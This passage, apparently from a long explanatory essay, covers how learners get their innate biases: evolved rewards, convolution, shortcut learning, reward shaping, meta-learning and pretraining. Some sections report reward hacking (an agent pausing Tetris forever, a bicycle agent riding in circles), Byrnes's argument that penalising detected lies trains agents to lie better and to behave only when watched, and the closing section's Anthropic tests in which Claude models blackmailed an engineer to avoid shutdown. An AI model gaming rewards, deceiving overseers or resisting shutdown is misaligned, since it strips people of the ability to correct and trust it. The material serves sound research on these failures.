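In all five runs a, the reward for food, became positive for nearly every agent, and usually greater than 4. The reward for movement, b, varied more. In three runs it became slightly negative, so the agents disliked effort, and in the other two it became strongly positive. Movement uses energy, but a newborn that enjoys moving will start to explore before it has ever found food. The same reward may make it waste energy later, once it knows how to forage. When the food supply kept moving from one corner of the world to another, b was mostly negative in all five runs.

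How far the rewards evolved depended heavily on the strength of selection. In a smaller world with the same amount of food, agents lived much longer and ate more, and neither reward evolved far from its starting value. Agents that find food easily can survive without a large reward for eating it.

The researchers also added a poisonous food that reduced an agent's energy and that agents could tell apart from ordinary food. In most runs, the agents still evolved a positive reward for eating the poison, though a smaller one than for ordinary food. The evolved reward for food that was merely low in energy ranged from clearly negative to positive. The researchers conclude that one main reward leads the evolution of the whole system, while less important rewards can drift in many directions. An evolved drive is therefore not necessarily useful, and a single evolved population may be a poor guide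 to which drives an agent needs.

The researchers also had to make survival easy enough for evolution to continue. When they doubled the energy cost of moving, all ten test populations died out within about a million steps. When they doubled the cost of staying alive, nine out of ten did. As in the earlier searches, people chose what the rewards could depend on.

### What the generations cost

Hinton and Nowlan counted organisms to compare how much work evolution takes with and without learning. Fifty generations of 1,000 make 50,000 organisms, far fewer than the million or so possible brains. But each organism makes up to 1,000 guesses, so a single generation can make nearly a million, about one for every possible brain. Counting organisms is reasonable in nature, where a guess takes far fewer resources than a new organism. On a computer, however, most of the work goes into the guesses,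 and a program that tried every possible brain in order would be certain to find the answer within 1,048,576 tries.

Santos and colleagues also report that a population of 100,000 organisms that don't learn solves the problem in about as many generations as 1,000 organisms with 1,000 guesses each. By that measure, one additional organism is worth about ten guesses, whereas Hinton and Nowlan had suggested that a guess could be almost as useful as an organism.

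The computation that evolution requires is easier to justify if many later learners benefit. Midler and Pan Vazquez, in a study that the journal eLife assessed, evolved networks for 4,000 generations and cut the training they needed from 1,597 epochs (passes through the training material) to 148. Each later network thus needs 1,449 fewer epochs. If, for illustration, each generation had 100 networks that each trained for ten epochs, evolution would take four million epochs, and about 2,760 later networks would have to train before the total reduction matched that number.

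That might be worthwhile for a network that people will retrain thousands of times, but not for one they will train once. The benefit must also carry over to the tasks that matter. Midler and Pan Vazquez's evolved network scored no better than an untrained one on a pole-balancing task.

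## Biases written by human designers

An engineer who knows a useful bias can write it into a learner without simulating evolution. Engineers have most often written biases into the structure of neural networks and into reward functions.

### Convolution

A photograph enters a network as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel. In a fully connected layer, every unit has a separate weight for every pixel, and nothing in the layer reflects which pixels are neighbours. If someone scrambled the pixels of every picture in the same way, the layer would learn just as well.

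A convolutional layer has locality built in, because each unit takes its input from one small patch of the picture. The units also share a single set of weights, called a filter, so a pattern has the same effect wherever it appears. The textbook chapter *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* gives the example of a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel greyscale picture, for which a fully connected layer with one output per pixel would need a trillion weights. The table shows how many of these weights each assumption removes if the patches are 5 by 5 pixels.

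| How the outputs connect to the picture | Weights |
|---|---|
| Every output to every pixel | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Every output to its own patch, with its own weights | 25,000,000 |
| Every output to its own patch, with shared weights | 25 |

Real layers use many filters, but even 100 of them would need only 2,500 weights.

Suppose a filter has the weights −1 and +1 and slides along a row of pixels, subtracting each pixel from the next. On the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 it gives 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. On the row 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 it gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The output marks the edge in both cases, and a later layer that keeps only the largest value gets 1 both times. A fully connected layer would have to learn to detect the edge separately at each position.

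LeCun (1989) found with simple digit images that a network's structure strongly affects how well it generalises. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) then tightly constrained a network's structure to suit reading handwritten digits. On digits from American zip codes, its error rate was 1 per cent when it could reject about 9 per cent of them as too uncertain.

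Without this bias, a network can learn where objects appear instead of what shape they are. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a fully connected network on pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures of this kind, but no better than guessing when the shapes could appear in other places, because it had learned the locations. Counting white pixels would also have worked in training, since the moons were smaller, so nothing in the training pictures favored shape over these other cues.

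Convolutional networks can learn where things are in a picture, so Geirhos and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that such a network, by design, could not have taken this shortcut. Networks often add a border of zeros around a picture, and at the left-hand border the filter above would respond to a plain white row as it would to an edge. Later layers can use such responses to work out where something is. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan, 2020) showed that convolutional networks learn absolute locations from border effects, even far from the border. Removing this information helped most when the dataset was small.

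### Shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a "shortcut" if it works on standard tests but fails when conditions change. A network may recognise cows in fields but not on a beach, because it has learned to detect grass. Another network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but did badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. Animals also learn shortcuts. Rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls were smelling the paint.

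Collecting more pictures does not solve the problem, since most cows stand on grass. Removing the shortcut by hand can also fail. Amazon's experimental hiring tool learned to favor men, and deleting applicants' names did not stop this because the names of women's colleges still indicated gender.

The most studied shortcut is texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) introduced the test described at the start, in which people nearly always go by shape rather than texture. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, went by shape in only 22 per cent of the cases where it chose either shape or texture. Texture is often enough to identify what is in the photographs in ImageNet, the standard labelled collection on which these networks trained. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right label among its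 five best guesses for 70 per cent of the photographs.

Convolution does not by itself make a network rely on texture, even though it starts from small patches. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted every training picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, texture no longer predicted the label, and the same network's preference for shape rose to 81 per cent. The table shows how the training pictures affected its other abilities.

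| Training pictures | Ordinary photographs labelled correctly (%) | Score for locating objects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| Repainted | 60.2 | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 76.7 | 75.1 |

Training on repainted pictures alone made the network much worse at recognizing ordinary photographs, but adding them to the ordinary ones helped. Training on repainted pictures also helped the network cope with almost every kind of distortion except blurring. The designers put the bias into the training pictures and did not change the network's structure. They could do this because they already suspected that the network was using texture as a shortcut.

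### Whether networks really prefer texture

Researchers have recently questioned the test itself. Its score is

shape preference = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

which leaves out every answer that matches neither. A network that gives 10 shape answers, 5 texture answers and 85 wrong ones scores 67 per cent. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also shows pictures in which the supposed texture contains recognisable outlines of the object it came from.

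In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) add that the texture fills the background as well as the object, which gives texture an unfair advantage with networks. The human volunteers answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have prompted them to think of shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. With texture smoothed away, a conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy. When they cut the pictures into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the shapes of parts, it kept only 28 per cent, while people kept 76 per cent. Burgert and colleagues concluded that the network depends mainly on local shape. The same network with a modern training procedure kept 62 per cent on the shuffled pictures, so much of the weakness came from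 training and not from convolution.

Shuffling may simply do more damage than smoothing, however. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to compare equal amounts of damage. They described each picture by a fixed set of measurements and calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage is then

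damage = 1 − J after the change / J before it

If J falls from 2 to 1, for example, the damage is 0.5. At similar levels of damage, blurring reduced the performance of all five convolutional networks more than distorting shapes did, which suggests that they depend more on texture than on shape after all.

The matching may not explain the whole reversal. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the shuffling with a smoother warping of the picture. Even at one fixed setting, before any matching, the convolutional networks kept an average of 68 per cent of their accuracy after blurring and 72 per cent after warping. The result seems to depend heavily on the method used to destroy shape. Both studies find that some newer networks do better. The five transformers in the 2026 study kept an average of 84 per cent in both conditions.

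Shortcuts remain a problem in larger systems. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on pictures and text still use backgrounds to identify objects, even when the object is absent or hard to see. The models perform better when objects and backgrounds occur together less often in the training data. But *SPELUNKA* (2026) points out that nobody knows in advance which misleading associations a model has learned, and finding them is still difficult.

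*Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) applies a designed form of attention to robots by hiding the parts of the scene that don't matter for the task. Hand-written remedies work best on shortcuts that people have already noticed. For example, another remedy the paper reviews trains a network to do well on the group of examples where it performs worst, but someone must first label which examples each shortcut affects.

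### Paying a learner to get closer

Agents can find shortcuts in reward functions as well. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing. Such behaviour can arise when the reward doesn't quite match what the designer wanted, even if the agent never tampers with the reward signal.

Bonuses for progress are a common source of trouble. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), a simulated agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) gives the distance to the goal as 1,000 metres. An agent rewarded only on arrival would almost never receive a reward, so Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres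 around its starting point, earning the bonus on the part of each lap that took it towards the goal.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a smaller version. Four places lie in a row, and the goal comes after the fourth. Each step between places gives a reward of −1, and the step into the goal gives 100. A designer then adds a bonus of 3 for each step forward between places. An agent that steps forward and back now gets (3 − 1) − 1 = 1. With no discounting, repeating this once more before going to the goal always increases the total reward, so the agent never goes there.

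The repair is to charge the agent 3 for each step back. The table gives total rewards from the first place to the goal.

| Route | No bonus | Bonus for going forward | Same bonus, with a charge for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One extra step back and forth | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten extra steps back and forth | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the charge, every route to the goal gains exactly 9, so the straight route is still the best.

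### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its usual reward plus

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. However the designer chooses the potentials, the best policy with the bonus is also the best policy without it. In the example, the four places have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the goal also has 9, and γ is 1.

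The reason is that nearly all the potentials cancel. If the agent passes through situations s₀, s₁ and so on up to sₙ, its discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

With γ below 1, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero over time, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. With γ equal to 1, a loop ends where it began, so Φ(sₙ) equals Φ(s₀) and the bonuses for riding in circles add up to zero. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added bonus can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

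The theorem doesn't specify which potentials are useful. The ideal potential of a situation is the total reward the agent could expect from there if it acted perfectly. A designer who knew that would have little need for a learner, but a rough estimate can still help. Klassen describes a grid from the original experiments in which each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Otherwise the agent moves in a random direction. A square eight steps from the goal should take about 8 / 0.8 = 10 steps, so its potential is −10.

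In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora showed that a learner with potential-based shaping bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonus but starts with the potentials as its estimates of future reward. The designer in effect supplies an initial estimate of the value function, which experience can then correct.

An agent's experience does not correct its reward function. If pausing Tetris forever is the best policy under the original reward, it remains the best policy whatever shaping potentials the designer adds.

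Designers often adjust rewards by trial and error. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes an agent that Sony built for the racing game Gran Turismo. Its reward was based on how fast it advanced along the track, but it learned to follow an opponent that was fast enough rather than risk a collision, so the developers added a separate reward for overtaking. For the team game Dota, OpenAI used a reward that combined many signals experts thought would lead to winning. Agents that were rewarded only according to whether they won or lost learned about ten times more slowly, and their progress stalled for a while.

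### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, the textbook author who advises against rewarding how an agent reaches its goal, also objects to hand-built knowledge more generally. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that such knowledge helps at first and is satisfying to add, but that progress later levels off. He attributes the large advances to search and learning, which can use more computation as it becomes cheaper.

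Sutton's examples cover several decades. In 1997, a program using deep search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only methods for discovering knowledge and leave out the knowledge itself, including ideas about space and objects.

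Even his own account of vision includes designed biases. Modern networks, he writes, use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", but convolution builds in an assumption about space. Without some assumption of this kind, a network could not generalise at all, as the oatmeal example showed. The disagreement is therefore about how much to build in and how general it should be. Locality, for example, is useful for nearly every photograph, so it is a more general bias than a rule about the value of a bishop, which is useful only in chess.

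Some evidence still favours Sutton's argument. The stricter form of convolution that Kayhan tested helped most with small datasets, and transformers, which have less spatial structure built in, outperformed convolutional networks in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues. A designed bias may help a learner that has few examples and matter much less once it has many. Sutton's argument is therefore weaker for animals, which have only one lifetime to collect examples.

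The lesson is also harder to apply to rewards, because Sutton's examples all have a clear measure of success, such as winning a game or recognising a word. More computation helps find better ways to win, but it can't determine what a household robot should be trying to do. Mathewson wants to extend the lesson to rewards and stop writing them by hand, but still expects them to come from people, through large collections of human preferences.

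### A field of reward-function design

Steven Byrnes thinks researchers have neglected the design of reward functions. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he observes that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning may spend only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be. Yet the reward function has an enormous effect for such a tiny part of the code. If someone reverses the rewards for winning and losing in a program that learns board games, it will become very good at losing. Byrnes sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where far more research goes into how the brain learns from rewards than into which rewards are innate.

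He compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. In practice these are the same if the reward function is based only on behaviour, because it can punish only detected lies. Suppose an agent gains 10 points for an undetected lie and loses 100 for a detected one. If it gets caught 20 per cent of the time, it loses an average of 12 points per lie. If it learns to lie well enough to get caught only 5 per cent of the time, it gains an average of 4.5 points per lie, and the penalty has trained it to lie better.

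Byrnes calls rewards of this kind "behaviourist" because they depend only on actions and the state of the world. In *Reward Function Design*, a companion essay, he argues that they will eventually lead powerful agents to behave well only while someone is watching. The alternative is a reward that also depends on what the agent is thinking. Curiosity is a simple example, since it depends on the agent's own predictions. Byrnes believes compassion also works this way. A person who knows that a decision will hurt a stranger can feel bad about it even if nobody will ever find out.

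The essay makes three further distinctions:

- Generalisation can happen before the reward, as when a mere warning about a spider makes a person flinch, or only after it. If only the sight of a spider were punishing, a person could learn to feel better by closing their eyes.
- Training can fit an agent's desires to the reward too closely or too loosely. With too close a fit, an agent rewarded for human approval might force people to give it. Stopping the training early avoids some of this but leaves the agent's desires in new situations harder to predict. The pauses in learning that Byrnes proposes for the brain's predictors would be a more selective version of this.
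- Some desires concern only how things end up, and others concern what happens along the way. An agent that wants people to end up in control could take power now and return it later. One that wants people to remain in control could not.

A reward that depends on thoughts could have the same weakness as the penalty for lying. If a detector misses some dishonest thoughts, training against it may favour the ones it misses. Byrnes offers no finished design, and writes that it would also be useful to learn that no good reward function exists.

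Byrnes argued that powerful AI will probably learn mainly from reward, as he thinks people do. He pointed out that a person can learn to drive in about a week, whereas self-driving cars took dozens of experts 15 years. Readers objected that a new driver already has years of experience of the world, and that people have spent a century redesigning roads to suit human drivers. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about rewards. Another reader asked whether the brain does reinforcement learning at all. Byrnes acknowledged that neuroscientists disagree, partly because they define the term differently.

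One reader proposed making an agent averse to risk by setting its satisfaction from wealth w to 1 − e^(−αw), where α sets how cautious it is. With α equal to 1, a guaranteed payment of 3 is worth 0.95, while a 90 per cent chance of unlimited wealth is worth 0.9. Such an agent would prefer a modest wage to a gamble on seizing power. The reader thought this would also make cheating on the reward impossible, but someone would still have to judge whether the agent had earned its wage.

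Another reader suggested letting simulations search for good reward functions. Byrnes agreed that trial and error might be the only way to set some numbers, such as the relative strengths of different drives. But he thinks people first need enough theory to define a set of candidates that includes at least one good one. He also warned that a reward function that works in a simulation may fail outside it, for example by producing an AI that feels compassion for other AIs but not for people.

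## Biases found by gradient descent, program search and pretraining

Trial and error can set the strengths of drives without breeding a population. If a program can calculate how a small change to a drive would alter the result of learning, it can improve the drive directly.

### Adjusting a drive by its derivative

In gradient-based meta-learning, a program trains a learner and measures its performance. The program then calculates the derivative of that performance with respect to something the learner started with, such as its initial weights or its reward function. It changes those weights or that function slightly in the direction that improves performance, then trains a new learner.

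Suppose an agent can pick up a key or ignore it. The key is worth nothing in itself, but it lets the agent later open a box worth 1 point. The agent picks up the key with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is its only weight. Every new agent starts with θ = 0, so p is 0.5. It also has a built-in reward η, initially 0, for picking up the key.

In the inner loop, the agent takes one learning step of size 4:

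θ′ = θ + 4 × η × p(1 − p) = 0 + 4 × η × 0.25 = η

Here p(1 − p) is how fast p rises as θ rises. The trained agent's expected score is p′, its new probability of picking up the key. The outer loop needs to know how p′ depends on η, and the chain rule gives

dp′/dη = p′(1 − p′) × dθ′/dη = p′(1 − p′) × 1

When η is 0, the derivative is 0.25. An outer step of size 2 therefore raises η to 0.5, and the next new agent learns from that reward.

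| Round | η | p′ after training | Derivative | New η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 1.69 |

By the fourth round, a new agent picks up the key 80 per cent of the time after one step of learning, although nobody wrote a reward for keys. The same calculation can improve starting weights if the program differentiates p′ with respect to the initial θ instead. MAML, which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine published in 2017, does this for all the weights of a network.

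Selection among slightly different values of η would on average move η in the same direction as the derivative, but it would have to test many values. The derivative gives the direction after one lifetime, even for a reward function with a million adjustable numbers. However, the program must be able to differentiate every step from the starting point to the score, and a long lifetime has many steps.

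### Learned rewards

Singh's team had found rewards for the box experiments by testing 54,000 candidates. Singh later helped replace this search with gradient-based optimization. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), Zheng, Oh and colleagues used a neural network as the reward function and gave it a memory of everything the agent had done in its life. Each life began with a random policy and a new task, so only the reward function carried over from one life to the next. Because a life could involve thousands of learning steps, they differentiated through a limited number of them and trained another network to estimate the score from the remaining steps.

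In one grid world, an invisible goal stayed in the same place throughout each agent's life of 200 episodes. The learned reward drew agents to squares they had not visited, but only until they found the goal. Two hand-written curiosity rewards, one of them Pathak and colleagues', tended to keep agents exploring even after they found it. In another world, agents needed a key to open any of three boxes, whose values changed from life to life. Agents that received only the task's own points didn't learn to open any box, while agents with the learned reward explored almost as well as possible.

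In the third example, two objects swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward for going to the better object turned negative. This made the agent's choices less settled, so it adapted faster after the swap.

Zheng and colleagues also compared their method with RL², which carries over a whole trained policy instead of a reward. RL² did better on the original tasks because its agents already knew how to move around, but they did badly when the researchers reversed the controls. Agents with reversed controls or extra diagonal moves could still learn from the learned reward. So could agents that used Q-learning, although the researchers had found the reward using agents with a different learning rule. A reward specifies what to reach but not how to reach it, which is also why evolved goals helped in Batali and Grundy's third world.

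Unlike an innate taste for sugar, however, this reward function records which objects the agent has tried, information that the agent's policy can't carry from one episode to the next. Performance fell sharply when the researchers limited the reward function to the current step. Some of the benefit therefore comes from giving the agent a memory rather than from a better choice of goals.

### Searching for a curiosity rule

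Gradient descent can tune the numbers in a reward function but can't easily find its form, since adding or removing one operation may change the function's behaviour completely. In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) searched through short programs instead. Each program combined up to seven operations, such as training a small network or comparing an observation with stored ones, and produced the agent's curiosity reward. After they removed duplicates and programs that could not work, about 52,000 remained.

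They scored each program by how many different squares an agent visited in a simple grid world. To save time, they stopped poor runs early and used each program's operations to predict whether it was worth trying. These predictions were only moderately accurate (a correlation of 0.54), but they let the team test only half the programs. The search took the equivalent of 13 days on a single graphics processor. About one program in 200 was clearly better than the rest.

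The best one used only five operations, and Alet and colleagues believe it was new. It trains a network to predict the agent's action from the observation that follows. The reward is the difference between the network's predictions for the new observation and the previous one. Since the network learns to imitate the agent's policy, the agent gets a large reward for moving between places where it tends to act differently.

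A second search looked for the best way to combine the curiosity reward i with the task's reward r. With t for the current step and T for the length of the agent's life, it found

combined reward = [(1 + i − t/T) × i + (t/T) × r] / (1 + i)

If i is 0.1 and r is 1, the combined reward is 0.10 at the start of life, 0.51 halfway through and 0.92 at the end. So the agent explores at first and gradually turns to the task, roughly as young animals play more than adults do.

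Alet and colleagues then tried the 16 best programs on two simulated walking robots, whose senses and movements differ from the grid-world agent's. The table gives a range of one standard deviation around the average score.

| Source of the curiosity reward | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random numbers | −95 to −40 | 319 to 525 |
| Programs found by the search | 68 to 80 | 589 to 651 |
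| Published human designs | 67 to 99 | 628 to 693 |

The search thus found programs that did about as well on these robots as human researchers' designs, after testing them in a single small world. But the team chose the operations with published designs in mind, and these operations could not express learning progress, the kind of reward that worked well despite noise in Hou and colleagues' comparison. The search also involved no evolution, since the programs were independent entries on a list and none descended from another.

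### A discovered learning rule

The largest of these searches looked for a learning rule and did not change the reward. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind applied an earlier idea on a much larger scale. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) had introduced a method for discovering both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions.

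The agent produces a policy and several lists of numbers, some with no predefined meaning. A second network, the learning rule, takes as input what the agent has recently done, predicted and received, and sets targets for all of these outputs. The agent adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets. After several updates, the program measures how much reward the agent collects and uses the derivative of that amount to adjust the learning rule so that the reward increases.

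The researchers found one version of the rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. They normalised each score as

(agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

so that 1 means human level. They then averaged the middle half of the results, to stop a few extreme games from dominating. Disco57 scored 13.86 by this measure, higher than any learning rule that people had designed, according to *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). It also worked on games that had played no part in its discovery, including Crafter, a survival game, and NetHack, a very long dungeon game. Disco103, which came from a more varied set of 103 environments, was stronger still.

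Oh and colleagues found that the numbers without a set meaning were useful for predicting events such as large rewards and moments when the policy would become less certain. A value function predicts total future reward, so the search had found something else to predict, which people had not thought to include.

The paper's abstract says the rule is learned from "a population of agents". These agents learn in parallel in different environments, which provides varied experience, and their results contribute to the gradient for a single shared rule. This isn't evolution, because the agents don't compete to reproduce and there are no competing rules.

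It remains unclear whether gradients are the best way to find such rules. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that hardly anyone had compared the available methods. Disco57 also doesn't determine what an agent should want, which the game designers had already settled by deciding what earns points.

### Language models that write rewards

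Programs can also search for rewards by asking a language model to write them. The best-known early system is Eureka, introduced by Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues in 2023. It gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the source code of a simulated world, and asked for 16 reward functions. Eureka trained a new agent from scratch with each function and used a human-written measure to score how well the agent did the task. It then showed GPT-4 the best function, with a record of how the value of each part had changed during training, and asked for 16 improved versions. It did this for five rounds.

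The resulting rewards worked better than ones written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks, mostly for robots. A run tested only 80 reward functions, far fewer than Singh's 54,000, because GPT-4 had been trained on a great deal of code and could rule out most bad ideas before testing. In 2024 the group extended the method to real robots by having the model also choose how much to vary properties such as friction in the simulator. A robot dog trained this way could balance on a yoga ball.

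Newer systems change learning rules and training methods as well as rewards. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly edits and tests programs, to find learning rules for games with hidden information, such as poker. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training for other language models. Each agent tried to reduce one fault, such as deception. It searched the literature, proposed a method and data, trained a model for about half an hour, and kept revising its approach.

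The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents with human ideas didn't help. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had not used and to models up to 4.7 times as large, so they were not specific to one test. But Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing tests already measured, and someone still has to decide what counts as a fault, much as a person has to define success for Eureka.

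Whether this is evolution depends on the definition. Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, describe evolutionary methods as repeated variation, evaluation and selection in a population of candidates. Eureka fits this description. It also compares learners over their whole lifetimes, because it trains a new learner with each reward function. AlphaEvolve is explicitly named as an evolutionary method.

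But GPT-4's revisions differ from mutations because they respond to what went wrong, whereas a mutation is no more likely to occur if it would help. GPT-4 also starts with reward functions that resemble ones people have written. Feedback between rounds did help, since Ma and colleagues got worse results from keeping the best of 32 first attempts than from running two rounds of 16. Still, five rounds of selection could not have built these rewards from random code, so most of the useful bias was in the language model before selection began.

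### Passing a network through a small genome

A genome is far too small to list the starting strength of every connection in a brain. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), from Anthony Zador's group at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, applies a similar limit to artificial networks. Each unit in a network gets a label of 0s and 1s, and a much smaller "genomic" network takes the labels of two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

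The main network first trains on its task for a few steps. The genomic network then learns to approximate the resulting weights. It can't memorise them all, so it has to find patterns in them. The main network starts again from the approximated weights, and the cycle repeats. The table shows how well the main network performs with weights generated by the genomic network, before any further training.

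| Task | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent in each case. When the researchers shuffled the weights generated for the digits, the network did no better than guessing, so its ability depended on the arrangement of the weights as well as their typical sizes. In the video game BeamRider, a network kept nearly all its skill even at about 3,500-fold compression.

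When trained to control a simulated running cheetah, networks that started with random weights often learned to make it tumble on its head or slide on its back, which earned about as much reward as running. Networks that started from compressed weights made it run normally. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest that odd tricks are harder to compress. When they increased gravity by half, the compressed networks also relearned much faster than direct copies of trained ones. However, the compression was only 4.9-fold, and the learning curves come from four training runs.

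Compression didn't reliably produce a bias that helped with new tasks. A network that started with compressed weights from handwritten digits was slower to learn to recognise clothes. Weights from photographs did help with house numbers. Carrying over all nine layers cut training from about 20 passes through the pictures to about one, the same saving as from an uncompressed copy. When only the first layer was carried over, the network reached 50 per cent accuracy after 3.2 passes with compressed weights, compared with 4.8 with uncompressed ones. Carrying over only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights. Even on the original photographs, compressed weights gave the network a head start but did not make it improve any faster after that.

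Gradient descent runs both loops. Shuvaev and colleagues call the outer loop Lamarckian, after the old theory that children inherit what their parents learned, because each round writes trained weights back into the genome. Real genes can't do that. The method shows that a small code can hold useful innate abilities and that a program can find such a code without selection, but it doesn't show how evolution finds one. They estimate that the human cortex would need at least 100,000-fold compression. They expect their method to scale well because doubling the number of units adds only one digit to each label, but they haven't tested it at close to that size.

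### Pretraining as a replacement for evolution

Engineers now most often start from a pretrained network, which isn't built from a small genome. Pretraining adjusts a language model's weights to predict the next word in an enormous collection of mostly human text, before any training by reward. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called this "crappy evolution". He argued that a newborn zebra can run within minutes because of evolution, not reinforcement learning. Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can train a network to imitate text until it is ready to learn from reward.

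Reinforcement learning needs such a starting point because reward can only strengthen behavior the learner has tried, and a network with random weights would almost never try anything sensible. If it chose among 50,000 words at random, it would produce a particular ten-word answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. After pretraining, a model often produces a reasonable answer within a few attempts, and reward can then make such answers more common.

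Pretraining also supplies concepts that would be hard to write into a reward function. In *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that models trained on human text now understand human values "fairly innately". The article also cites Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as saying that pretraining gives models many humanlike motivations.

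Pretraining differs from evolution in several ways. Natural selection acted on the consequences of ancestors' behaviour, whereas pretraining scores a prediction by whether it matches the text. A model gets as much credit for predicting a liar's next sentence as an honest person's. Pretraining also copies far more facts into the weights than any genome could hold. A large model's weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes, while the human genome fits in less than one. Karpathy thought this might be a disadvantage, because a model that can rely on memory has less need to reason. Zador's results give this concern some support, at least where compression removed the cheetah's tricks.

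Animals also differ from pretrained models in having an evolved steering subsystem that rewards and punishes them throughout life. Pretraining produces something closer to Byrnes's learning subsystem alone. The model contains information about what people find painful or shameful, but has no separate, fixed circuit that responds to those things. Developers have to add a reward later, and it usually stops when training ends.

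Pretraining text also came from people, who already had evolved drives and senses. Pretraining avoids repeating evolution partly by copying evolution's results, so its success can't show that a learner could have acquired the same biases in a world without evolved animals.

### How far later training reaches

After pretraining, developers train a model to behave as they intend. Anthropic tests the result with fictional dilemmas in which a model can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that some Claude models did such things because their safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so a model acting on its own fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave, much of it probably from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the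 dilemma had a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently attached good behaviour to the Claude character more than to the model as a whole.

They then gave Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved on three such tests.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Examples of behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
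| The same kind of dilemma, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | about 3% |
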